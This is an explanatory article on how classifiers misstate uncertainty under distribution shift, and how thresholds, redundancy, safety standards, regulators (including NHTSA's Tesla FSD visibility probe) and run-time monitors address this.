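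Developers can achieve coverage within known groups by calculating a separate q for each class, or for blurred images using blurred calibration cases. They can also use a different score. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that the simple score gives the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard groups too rarely. An alternative, adaptive prediction sets, adds up the probabilities from the most likely class down to the true one and uses the total as the score.

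Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, tested that score on three models that match images with text descriptions. They set q for 90% coverage on ordinary ImageNet photographs, then tested the models on sketches of the same 1,000 classes. Overall coverage was about 86%, but 10–12% of the classes had coverage below 70%, and the worst classes had 0%. If the true coverage of each class were 90%, chance alone would put almost no class below 70% with 50 sketches per class.

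Setting a separate threshold for each class raised the worst class's coverage on photographs from about 20% to just over 50%, but hardly helped on sketches. The classes with poor coverage were those whose sketches the models misclassified, and accuracy on photographs barely predicted which classes these were. Raising the target coverage to 99.9% increased the worst class's coverage to only 31% for one model, with prediction sets that averaged 453 of the 1,000 classes. Only thresholds based on labelled sketches helped substantially, raising the worst class's coverage to 75%.

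### When the data change after calibration

The guarantee no longer holds when a sensor degrades after calibration, because the new readings don't come from the same population as the calibration data. If a scratched lens raises the share of blurred images from 10% to 50%, coverage in the camera example falls to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.45, or 70%, and nothing in the output indicates the drop.

*Predicted Class Correction* (2026) measured the effect by setting thresholds on clean ImageNet photographs and applying them to corrupted ones. The last column follows from the two before it:

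| Corruption and severity (out of 5) | Coverage | Empty sets | Non-empty sets without the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, 3 | 84.1% | 6.3% | 9.6% |
| Brightness, 5 | 74.6% | 10.3% | 15.1% |
| Contrast, 3 | 60.0% | 17.1% | 22.9% |
| Contrast, 5 | 5.3% | 75.7% | 19.0% |

A prediction set is empty when no class is probable enough to pass the threshold. An operator could treat empty sets as an alarm, which would catch most failures under the strongest contrast change. At severity 3, however, more sets contained only wrong classes than were empty.

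A change in the population can also make the sets look most precise where the model is most wrong. Suppose doctors want 95% coverage from the additive model of the two drugs and calibrate on patients from the three observed groups. The model gives the actual outcome a probability of 90% for nine patients in ten and 10% for the tenth, so the scores are 0.1 and 0.9, and q is 0.9. Each set includes every outcome with a probability of at least 10%, so all the observed patients get a set with both outcomes. The model gives patients who take both drugs a 0.14% probability of not recovering, so their sets contain only "recovers", which is correct for 10% of them.

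If developers know how the population has changed, they can reweight the calibration cases. In the scratched-lens example, each blurred case would count five times and each clear case about 0.56 times. These weights would match the new mixture and restore 90% coverage overall, provided the blurred calibration images resemble the new blurred images.

Estimating a change in the distribution of outcomes from noisy measurements can leave coverage well below its target. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) gives an example with a 90% target and an instrument whose signal is a sixteenth as strong as its noise. The instrument stays the same in the new population, but the outcomes follow a different distribution, which developers estimate from a sample of 2,000. Coverage is 89.9% if they have to estimate only the mean, but falls to 83.9% if they also have to estimate the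 variance.

Another approach is to allow for any change up to a chosen size. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) allows for small disturbances to all inputs and large ones to a few. For example, suppose a fault could raise every score by up to 0.05 and ruin 2% of the readings. Developers could then use roughly the 92nd percentile of the calibration scores instead of the 90th, and add 0.05. At most 8% of the prediction sets would miss the correct label because of ordinary errors and 2% because of ruined readings.

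Conformal methods that allow for a distribution shift require developers to guess its size. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested such methods on photographs with added noise, motion blur and fog. As the corruption increased, the standard method's coverage fell further below its 90% target. The methods that allowed for a shift had higher coverage, but a fixed allowance eventually proved too small, and a larger allowance makes the prediction sets larger. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a similar result for a method that needs no labels from the new population. On a collection of drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes, that method reached its target only with very large sets.

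Errors in the calibration labels are less harmful to coverage. According to *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025), noise that spreads the labels out raises the threshold, which keeps coverage of the true values above the target but makes the intervals very wide.

### Whether conformal prediction measures epistemic uncertainty

Researchers disagree about what the size of a prediction set means. Jiménez and colleagues hold that conformal prediction addresses a different problem from epistemic uncertainty, because it does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, and they see it as a complement to methods that do. *Epistemic Deep Learning* argues that conformal methods mainly capture aleatoric uncertainty.

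A conformal prediction set can contain both classes even when the outcome is perfectly predictable from the input. The two-class network that was wrong on 15% of cases could produce such sets purely because of its own errors. Set size responds to every kind of error in the calibration population, but it doesn't show which kind is responsible or which inputs it affects.

Prediction-set size is also a coarse measure, since with K classes it can express at most K levels of uncertainty. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) notes this limit and adds that nobody has formally established the measure's link with aleatoric uncertainty. Chau and Zargarbashi (2026), in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, recover finer distinctions by translating the conformal output into a credal set. But they prove that, for common forms of split conformal regression,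 such measures cannot distinguish one input from another. For instance, an interval of the prediction plus or minus 3 has the same width for every input.

*Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (Javanmardi, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that an ordinary classifier expresses only aleatoric uncertainty, so it applies conformal prediction to a model that outputs credal sets. Its guarantee for individual inputs requires valid credal sets, and the calibration data must include the true class probabilities, which most datasets lack.

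Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026) make the strongest argument for a direct connection in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*. They study full conformal prediction, an older and much slower version. It adds the new case to the data with each possible label in turn, retrains the model each time, and puts the labels that fit well enough in the prediction set. Where the model has little data, it can easily fit any label, so the set also includes wrong labels.

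Zargarbashi and colleagues measure this bending by how much a label's probability rises when the model learns from the new case with that label. For a Bayesian model, they prove that

variance of the label's probability = current average probability × rise

In the earlier example, two equally plausible parameter settings give forest probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.5. Updating the model with the information that this pixel is forest changes the settings' weights to 0.9 and 0.1, and the average rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Multiplying this rise of 0.32 by the original average of 0.5 gives 0.16, which equals the variance between the two settings. If both settings give 0.5, the average does not rise.

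In their experiments, an uncertainty estimate based on this rise did about as well as the best existing methods in many settings. The variance, however, is the disagreement among parameter settings within one model family. After a trial with 10,000 patients per observed group, training the additive model on one more patient who took both drugs would barely change its prediction of 99.86% for such patients, whatever the outcome. By this measure too, the model has almost no epistemic uncertainty about this prediction, which is wrong by 90 percentage points.

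## How missing uncertainty leads to unsafe decisions

An overconfident probability causes harm only if it changes a decision. Whether it does depends on the probability at which a system switches from one action to another, and this threshold should reflect how harmful each possible mistake would be.

Suppose a driverless shuttle uses a classifier's probability p that the road ahead is clear. Driving on when something is in the way costs 20 times as much as stopping for nothing. If a needless stop costs 1, the expected costs are

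proceed: 20 × (1 − p)
stop: 1 × p

The shuttle should proceed only if 20(1 − p) is smaller than p, which means only if p is above 20/21, or 95.2%.

If the classifier reports a 98% probability that the path is clear, proceeding has an expected loss of 0.40 and stopping 0.98, so the shuttle drives on. If allowing for the sensor's error lowers the probability to 87%, as it did for the icy road, proceeding has an expected loss of 2.60 and stopping 0.87, so the shuttle should stop. In 1,000 such situations, a shuttle that acts on the reported figure drives towards an obstacle 130 times, not the 20 its designers expect.

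| Cost of wrongly proceeding, in needless stops | Proceed only above | Action at 98% | Action at 87% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Proceed | Proceed |
| 5 | 83.3% | Proceed | Proceed |
| 20 | 95.2% | Proceed | Stop |
| 100 | 99.0% | Stop | Stop |

The missing uncertainty changes the action only if one kind of mistake is between about 7 and 49 times as bad as the other. If both are equally bad, it makes no difference here, because both probabilities are above 50%. Measuring accuracy would therefore not reveal the problem, since accuracy counts all mistakes equally.

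Underconfidence also leads to worse decisions. If the road is clear in 99% of cases but the classifier outputs 90%, the shuttle stops, with an expected loss of 0.99, when proceeding would have an expected loss of 0.20.

Very high cost ratios make the probabilities hard to check. At a ratio of 1,000 to 1, the threshold is 99.9%. Even if the classifier makes no mistakes on 3,000 independent test cases rated above the threshold, developers can only just rule out an error rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence.

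### Measuring again or assuming the worst

Metrologists already make decisions like the shuttle's. In conformity assessment, as Bilson and colleagues describe it, a laboratory compares a measured quantity, such as the mercury concentration in industrial water, with a permitted limit and reports the probability that the sample conforms.

Suppose the limit is 1.0, the reading is 0.9 and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the plausible true values follow a bell curve around the reading, the sample has an 84% chance of being below the limit. If wrongly accepting a sample costs 20 times as much as wrongly rejecting one, the laboratory should reject this sample and accept only those with readings below about 0.83.

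The limit for mercury is fixed, but many classifiers use a cutoff that someone chose from experience. Bilson and colleagues give the example of satellite images, where operators have long marked a pixel as cloud if its reflectance exceeds an empirical threshold. Choosing that threshold adds further uncertainty, which standard conformity assessment doesn't include.

For a single choice between proceeding and stopping, only the average probability matters, whether the doubt behind it is aleatoric or epistemic. The distinction matters when the system can gather more information. Suppose the shuttle can slow down and take a better reading, which adds 0.1 to its loss. If that reading would settle whether the road is clear, the shuttle avoids both mistakes and its loss is only 0.1, compared with 0.87 for stopping at once. But if the doubt is about whether a pedestrian on the kerb will step out,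 a sharper image may not help. The shuttle then stops anyway, and its loss is 0.97. With an overconfident classifier that reports 99.9%, the shuttle would skip the second reading in both cases, because the loss from proceeding would appear to be only 0.02.

Some systems have no single probability they can defend, only a set of possibilities. They can act on the worst of these, as a simulated car does in Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*. The car's cruise control relied on two image networks, one to find the vehicle ahead and one to find the lane. In rain and fog, their estimates could be far off, or they could miss a vehicle entirely. The method has two stages:

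1. Before use, a Bayesian neural network learns which true states of the car and its surroundings could lie behind a given output of the image networks.
2. During the drive, the controller acts on the riskiest state in that set. For example, if the estimated gap is 40 metres and the plausible range is 25 to 45, it brakes as though the gap were 25.

Miao and colleagues tested this on 45 scenarios in which the original system had violated its safety requirements. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them and increased the average completion time by only 2.8%. The researchers suspect that the learned set sometimes left out the true state in the other 12. The method needs a wide enough set, but not exact probabilities within it. It also relies on experts to list the conditions that affect the networks, so a condition missing from that list can still cause an accident.

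### Heart rhythms and a change of sensor

A missed diagnosis can do far more harm than a needless referral. If it is again 20 times as harmful, a doctor should refer every patient whose probability of atrial fibrillation is above 1/21, or 4.8%. Errors in small probabilities can then change the decision, since a patient at 10% would be referred and a patient at 3% would not, although both are probably healthy.

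The heart-rhythm classifier that Bilson and colleagues tested had an error rate of 21%. Its uncertainty estimate left out uncertainty from the choice of model and did not separate the other sources. A doctor who sees an uncertain result therefore can't tell whether a second recording would help. It would help if a loose sensor caused the uncertainty, but not if the network had never learned that patient's kind of rhythm.

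The error rate is itself uncertain because only 24 people were tested. Recordings from one person tend to resemble one another, so the mistakes may be concentrated in a few people. In the extreme case, a network could get every recording wrong for five people and every recording right for the other 19. If each person contributed the same number of recordings, its error rate would be 20.8%. Five out of 24 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 40%.

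A change of device can make a classifier less reliable even when the patients are the same. This happened with an unfamiliar camera in the eye-disease study by D'Amour and colleagues. However, the study scored the networks only on how well they ranked patients, so it doesn't show whether the probabilities fell on the right side of a threshold.

In simulations by Luijken and colleagues, a model's calibration slope fell to 0.38 when its input readings were noisier than those it was trained on. As a rough estimate, if the model is otherwise right on average, a stated risk of 3% then corresponds to a true risk of about 21%. A clinic that bought noisier sensors would send a patient with that stated risk home, at an expected loss of 4.2 compared with 0.79 for a referral. Before it could refit the model, the clinic would have to realise that the new sensors were noisier and collect labelled recordings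 from them.

### When two channels agree

Engineers often protect against a faulty component by adding a second one. If each of two channels fails once in 1,000 cases and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. But some failures may have a common cause, such as a dirty lens on a camera that both channels use. If q is the failure rate of each channel and β the share of its failures that come from common causes, then

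P(both fail) = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.00000081, so common causes account for over 99% of the joint failures.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both channels fail |
|---|---|
| None | Once in 1,000,000 cases |
| 1% | Once in about 91,000 |
| 10% | Once in about 9,900 |
| All | Once in 1,000 |

Adding a third channel barely helps if it uses the same camera as the other two. Three independent channels would fail together once in a billion cases, but if a tenth of each channel's failures affect all three, the rate stays at about one in 10,000.

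Testing each channel separately measures its failure rate, q, but not β, the fraction of failures the channels share. To estimate β, engineers have to run both channels on the same cases and count how often they fail together. In 30,000 cases they should see about three joint failures if a tenth of the failures are shared, and almost certainly none if the channels are independent. The test cases must also include the conditions that cause shared failures, such as low sun if glare blinds both channels.

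Shared errors also distort the probability a system calculates when two classifiers agree. Suppose each is right 90% of the time, whether or not the road is clear, and clear and blocked roads are equally common. If both classifiers report "clear" and their errors are independent, the odds that the road is clear are 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, a probability of 98.8%. If they always make the same mistakes, the second classifier adds no information and the probability is still 90%. A shuttle that wrongly assumed independence would calculate 98.8% and proceed, even though at 90% the expected loss is 2.0 for proceeding and 0.9 for stopping.

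Two networks can make the same mistakes even if they use separate cameras. They may come from the same model family, learn from the same wrongly labelled examples, or have training data that is missing the same kind of case. The additive models of the two drugs all predicted the same 99.86% chance of recovery because they shared limitations of this kind.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

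The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is investigating a possible shared failure in Tesla's cars. Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies only on cameras to perceive the road. A separate function, the degradation detection system, is supposed to detect when the cameras' view has become too poor and warn the driver.

The regulator opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis (EA26002) on 18 March 2026. Sriram and Shepardson of Reuters describe an engineering analysis as a required step before NHTSA can seek a recall. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes. One crash was fatal and another injured someone. The regulator also planned to analyse six more recent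 incidents that might be related.

In the crashes that NHTSA had reviewed, Tesla's system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings where the warning was missing or late. In each of these, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

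The cars rely on the same cameras to detect other vehicles and to check visibility, so glare that hides a vehicle also spoils the images used for that check. The driver is a further safeguard only if the warning comes in time. Suppose a car is travelling at 108 kilometres per hour towards a stationary vehicle, the alert sounds two seconds before impact, and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. Hard braking over the remaining 15 metres reduces the speed at impact only to about 97 kilometres per hour.

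The public record doesn't show what probabilities the networks produced in these crashes. They may have assigned a high probability that the view was clear, or some probability that it wasn't, but too little to trigger a warning. Fixing the first fault would require better training data or another kind of sensor, while a lower warning threshold might be enough to fix the second.

The regulator has asked Tesla for the information that could settle this. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, contains 24 requests. These include the confidence value that triggers each alert, the cutoffs and error counts of two versions of the visibility check, and the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust. The regulator also asks whether updates meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility led the software to miss more real hazards. The same trade-off between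 needless stops and wrong decisions to proceed sets the shuttle's threshold.

NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Even a correct estimate of the probability of poor visibility helps little if the driver doesn't notice the warning.

Tesla asked for more time on eight of the requests, including those about the alert threshold and false braking. NHTSA moved the deadline for these from 12 August to 23 September in its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). By early December 2026, Tesla's answers were not public, and there was no report of a recall or the case closing. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) ask more broadly how much the public can learn from redacted federal crash records.

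Tesla has repeatedly said that the system cannot drive itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times, according to ABC News' *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*. Tesla also told the regulator that an update to the degradation detection system might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. When the analysis began, the regulator did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. According to the document that closed the preliminary phase, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla said in April 2025 that a new way of processing camera signals, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the degradation from glare.

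Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has also argued that cameras alone are safer than cameras with radar. Tesla began removing radar in 2021, while other makers of autonomous vehicles add sensors such as lidar, which measures distance with laser light (The Republic). Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which Musk wrote that radar lowers the signal-to-noise ratio. In the same exchange, he conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed.

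Musk's argument could be right on average but wrong in fog. Suppose a needless stop counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed obstacle as 20, and the car stops whenever either sensor reports an obstacle. Suppose also that there is an obstacle in one case in 1,000, and that radar detects all of them but falsely reports one in 1% of clear cases. Radar then adds about 0.01 units of harm per case through needless stops. If cameras miss 1% of obstacles in good weather, radar prevents only 0.001 × 0.01 × 20 = 0.0002 units per case and makes the car worse overall. If cameras miss 90% in dense fog, radar prevents 0.018 units per case and is worth having.

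If a car's software could detect when its cameras were unreliable, it could follow the radar only at those times. The argument against using radar is therefore strongest for software that cannot estimate how reliable each sensor is.

Electrek, a news site openly critical of Tesla, infers from the title of an internal document, "Radar Saves Us", that Tesla knew of a safety gap. The document is not public, so the title is weak evidence. NHTSA considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system and has asked for the tests and correspondence behind it.

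### Whether testing the whole system is enough

Some developers may reply that a vehicle doesn't need trustworthy probabilities if it rarely crashes, because its networks' outputs are only internal numbers and what matters is how the complete system behaves. Engineers can drive it for millions of miles, count the crashes, and adjust the thresholds until the record is good enough. These tests also catch faults that a perfectly calibrated classifier would not prevent, such as weak brakes or a slow controller.

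Tesla makes a bold version of this argument in a post that NHTSA quotes in its letter. The company says its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD can therefore react safely to "whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". That rate is about 206 million miles a day.

Whole-system testing is practical for common conditions. If a system drives n miles without a serious crash, and those miles resemble later use, we can be 95% confident that its true serious crash rate is below about 3/n per mile. For example, three million miles without a serious crash would put the upper limit at about one per million miles.

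The same test can miss a serious danger in fog. Suppose one mile in 1,000 is foggy, and the system crashes once every 10,000 miles in fog but never otherwise. The three million test miles include only 3,000 in fog, with 0.3 expected crashes, so the system has a 74% chance of passing without a crash. Its overall rate of one crash per ten million miles meets the limit, but its crash rate in fog is 100 times the limit. Similarly, a conformal predictor can meet its average target while failing on blurred images.

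A fleet driving 206 million miles a day could test fog separately, collecting three million foggy miles in about 15 days. But a situation that arises once in ten million miles would take about 146 days to occur 3,000 times, the number needed to show that the system fails in fewer than one such case in 1,000. A situation that arises once in ten billion miles would take 400 years. A software update in the meantime would put the earlier results in doubt.

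These estimates also assume that the software drives every mile and that the company records every failure. Tesla's post refers to miles driven by the fleet, not by FSD, and NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode. Even those totals would not give a crash rate for fog or glare, because NHTSA didn't ask for mileage by visibility. Without suitable mileage data, the nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles can't be converted into a crash rate. The count may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

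Drivers' supervision also hides software failures. If drivers prevent 99 out of 100 crashes that the software would otherwise cause, a record of one crash per million miles means that the software alone would crash once every 10,000 miles. The fleet's record reflects the software and an attentive driver together, so it provides little evidence about safety when a driver has come to trust the system and looks away.

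Developers can also simulate rare conditions. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) took models that predict quantities such as air pollution and wind-turbine power and corrupted their inputs with eight kinds of simulated fault, including drift, noise, missing data and a sensor stuck at its last reading. They left the true outcomes unchanged.

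Models with the lowest error on clean data could get much worse under sensor faults, and the ranking on clean data did not always match the ranking under the worst fault. Chronos-2, a large pretrained model used without further training, deteriorated the most under the worst fault on two of the four datasets. A developer who chose a model by its error on clean data could therefore pick one that fails badly when a sensor breaks.

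Some remedies helped, but which worked best depended on the fault. Training on deliberately disturbed inputs worked best where wrong values did the most damage. Training on seven other kinds of simulated fault worked best on road-traffic data, where missing or frozen readings were the main problem. Windmann and colleagues conclude that a good result is evidence of robustness only in the scenarios tested, and that each deployment must be validated against its own recorded faults. They simulated one fault at a time, so the scores don't cover two sensors failing together in different ways. Their models forecast numbers, but the problem of choosing the right faults also applies to classifiers.

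Trustworthy probabilities do not remove the need for such tests, and they are no easier to verify in rare conditions. Checking whether a stated probability of 98% is correct in dense fog requires labelled cases from dense fog. Developers without such cases can still restrict what the system does in dense fog, using physical quantities they can measure on a test track.

One such quantity is the greatest distance at which the cameras detect an object, which NHTSA has asked Tesla to provide for clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. A car that reacts in one second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 105 metres to stop from 108 kilometres per hour. If its cameras detect a stationary vehicle only 60 metres away in fog, it has to slow to about 77 kilometres per hour to be able to stop in time. This speed limit doesn't depend on the classifier's confidence that the road is clear, but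 the car still has to detect the fog.

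## Safety standards, regulators and run-time monitors

Developers who want to put a classifier in a vehicle or a medical device have to persuade others that it is safe enough. They do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. They divide a broad claim into narrower ones until test results or analyses can support each of them, and they state their assumptions.

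In *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, Aravantinos and Schlicht stress that nobody can make a neural network safe in isolation, because safety is a property of the whole vehicle. The classifier's uncertainty matters to the safety case in two ways. Before deployment, developers have to show how often the classifier is wrong and under what conditions. After deployment, the vehicle can treat high uncertainty as a sign of a possible fault.

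### A safety case for a stop-sign detector

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example for the British standards body BSI. A camera and a neural network have to find road signs for a self-driving vehicle in the UK. The argument goes from the road to the network:

1. Engineers decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable.
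2. They turn this into requirements for the network. For example, it must detect stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of video frames, and place them within 1.2 metres of their true position.
3. Developers translate these into a test score of at least 0.90 on a scale that combines missed signs, false detections and position errors. The score has to hold across listed levels of rain, fog, glare and darkness, and for damaged or partly hidden signs.
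4. People outside the development team prepare the final test data.
5. The developers report any conditions in which the network falls short, so that the vehicle's engineers can compensate.

The chosen network kept its score above 0.90 up to a simulated haze level of 0.5, so the vehicle needs some other protection in thicker fog.

These requirements concern how often the network is right, not its probabilities. The 95% is also an average over frames. If every sign is visible for the same number of frames, a network could meet the target while missing one stop sign in 20 completely. To rule this out, the engineers would also have to specify how many frames of each sign the network must get right, a number that Hawkins leaves to the system's architect.

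The evidence also depends on assumptions. The 52,000 images came from German roads and a different camera, which the developers judged comparable. They added simulated fog, rain and glare where real examples were scarce. If the same fog simulation supplies both training and test images, the test cannot detect differences between simulated and real fog. The developers also trained many networks that met the requirements and selected one, but the safety case doesn't include the inputs on which the other networks disagreed with the selected one.

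### What the standards and regulators ask for

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design can't handle the situation, such as when low sun shines into a camera. Developers have to identify the system's weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends this approach to AI.

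Hawkins lists several requirements from ISO/PAS 8800 that bear on the assumptions a classifier's probabilities make about the choice of model and the inputs. Developers must justify that the selected AI technology can meet the safety requirements, and must report if it meets them for only some possible inputs. They must also define the driving conditions and the technical properties of the input data, such as image resolution.

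The specification leaves the details to each project. ISO explains in the introduction to its August 2024 draft that applications vary too much, and methods change too fast, for detailed requirements. The published version has a section on deriving safety requirements to manage uncertainty. The draft's advice on calibration and uncertainty estimates is in an informative annex, so developers don't have to follow it.

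Neither document is law, although a regulator or customer can require compliance with it. ISO/PAS 8800 is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. In February 2026, ISO moved it to stage 90.92, which means it is due for revision.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers describe their quality checks on input data, tell users about known limitations, and report performance with confidence intervals, including for relevant groups of patients. FDA guidance is not binding, even when final.

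The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, legally requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. Providers of these systems must state the accuracy in the instructions for use, along with foreseeable circumstances that could affect it and, where appropriate, specifications for the input data.

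These duties did not yet apply to AI in medical devices in late 2026. They were originally due to apply in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year. The Act leaves cars to EU vehicle law, and future rules under that law must take the Act's requirements into account.

A duty to report uncertainty is much weaker than a duty to account for each of its sources. Suppose a manufacturer tests a heart-rhythm classifier on 500 independent patients and reports an accuracy of 94%, with a 95% confidence interval from 92% to 96%. The interval reflects only chance variation in which patients were tested. It doesn't show how accuracy would change with a noisier sensor, or whether another model with the same score would disagree about a particular patient. The FDA's draft and the AI Act would have the manufacturer describe known limitations, but neither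 requires a separate estimate for each of the five sources that Bilson and colleagues list.

### Rejecting outputs and inputs

Safety engineers add run-time protection when they cannot make failures rare enough in advance. Aravantinos and Schlicht describe three tasks: listing possible faults, designing a way to detect each one, and deciding how the vehicle should react. The list has to be specific, because mistaking a pedestrian for a car may be more dangerous than the reverse. A detector's diagnostic coverage is the share of faults it catches.

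Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that developers can then avoid the difficult question of whether an uncertainty estimate is realistic, and need only choose a threshold and count the faults it catches. Jiménez and colleagues object to judging uncertainty estimates by their success at such tasks, because a good result doesn't show which kinds of uncertainty an estimate includes. Counting is enough to evaluate a detector on the listed faults, provided the test cases resemble those in use, but it doesn't show how the detector will handle an unlisted fault.

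The simplest detector is a rejection rule:

1. Choose a minimum probability, ideally from the cost of each kind of mistake.
2. Run the classifier and compare the probability of its top class with the minimum.
3. Pass the output on if it is high enough, and otherwise withhold it.
4. After a rejection, use a fallback, such as checking a map, alerting the driver or braking.

Step 4 depends on the system. A train can stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot.

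A second kind of check examines the input before the classifier uses it. In Hawkins's example, a separate program can reject images that are too dark, too noisy or show camera damage, and put the vehicle into a safe state. This check also helps with measurement error, because if it keeps the noise close to that in the training data, the network's probabilities can already account for it.

In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues measured how well both kinds of check work. To imitate unfamiliar conditions, they removed some kinds of attack or fault from the training data but left them in the test data. The table shows their results for a random forest on records of network attacks and of leaks in a metro train's equipment. The figures are percentages of all test cases, and the shares of correct outputs rejected are calculated from the paper's published rates.

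| Check | Network: errors missed | Network: correct outputs rejected | Metro: errors missed | Metro: correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | 0 | 12.6 | 0 |
| Fixed 80% minimum probability | 12.3 | 0.1 | 12.6 | 0.05 |
| Minimum set on validation data | 3.9 | 1.3 | 11.4 | 2.7 |
| Decision tree that checks the input | 2.4 | 13.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The fixed threshold caught almost none of the wrong answers, because nearly all of them had a probability above 80%. Oil leaks made up about 12% of the metro test data but were absent from the training data, so the classifier probably labelled most of them as normal operation with high confidence.

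For the third row, Zoppi and colleagues chose the minimum so that it would reject about 15% of cases. On the test data, it rejected only 9.7% of the network cases and 3.8% of the metro cases. A minimum tuned on familiar data can therefore reject fewer cases than intended when conditions change, even as errors become more common.

The input check was almost perfect on the metro data. On the network data it also caught most of the errors, but more than half of the outputs it rejected were correct. This type of decision tree learns from examples of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so it could miss a fault that looks like neither. Input checks also did badly for a network that classified pictures of fruit.

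### Uncertainty wrappers

Michael Kläs and colleagues at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software research institute, developed a method that estimates an error rate for the current conditions instead of relying on the classifier's own probability. They divide uncertainty into three parts. Model fit covers the errors that remain even with good inputs, data quality covers the effect of poor inputs, and scope compliance covers the chance that the system is being used outside its intended conditions. An uncertainty wrapper, a program around the classifier, combines them:

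1. Experts define the intended scope and list factors that could make the input worse, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens.
2. A decision tree uses these factors to divide labelled cases into groups with different error rates.
3. For each group, the developers use further labelled cases to calculate an upper limit on the error rate at a chosen confidence level.
4. In use, the wrapper measures the factors, looks up the limit for that group, and adjusts it for the chance that the case is out of scope.

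Suppose a sign classifier makes 40 mistakes on 1,000 images taken on rainy nights. The 95% upper limit on its error rate there is about 5.2%. If there is also a 1% chance that the vehicle is outside its intended area, and the wrapper counts every such case as an error, the total is 1 − 0.948 × 0.99, or 6.1%. With only 20 rainy-night images and no mistakes, the limit would be about 14%, so the wrapper reports higher uncertainty when there is little evidence.

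Because these limits are based on the classifier's actual mistakes, they include its bias, which an ensemble's spread leaves out. But every image in a group gets the same estimate. If some signs on rainy nights are much harder to recognise because of a factor that no expert listed, the wrapper will underestimate the uncertainty for those signs and overestimate it for the others.

### Monitors that look for mistakes

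A misclassification monitor tries to detect which individual outputs are wrong. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026), in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, built one called SPROUT, which needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs:

1. The classifier assigns a class to the input.
2. SPROUT calculates several uncertainty measures. Some use the classifier's probabilities, while others check whether different classifiers agree with it, whether it gives similar training examples the same class, or whether the input itself looks unusual.
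3. A further model, the adjudicator, uses these measures to predict whether the classifier is wrong.
4. If the adjudicator predicts a mistake, SPROUT rejects the output.

For classifiers trained on tables of labelled data, the researchers trained the adjudicator on more than 13 million predictions from nine classifiers on 26 datasets, then tested it on five other datasets. Developers can therefore reuse the adjudicator, but they have to fit most of the uncertainty measures to each new dataset.

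In the best case, a logistic regression was wrong on 22.63% of the network records in one dataset. SPROUT rejected 22.64% of the outputs and missed no errors, so it rejected only about one correct output per 10,000 cases. But SPROUT also contains tree-based classifiers, which usually do better than logistic regression on tabular data. It may have succeeded partly because stronger models were checking a weaker one, in which case the developers could deploy a stronger model instead.

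The results for images were mixed. On photographs of food, SPROUT reduced the AlexNet network's error rate from 16.7% to 3.3%, so it missed about a fifth of the errors. On flowers and facial expressions, it removed only a small share of the errors. The monitor also made classification four to five times slower, possibly too slow for a vehicle that has to brake in time.

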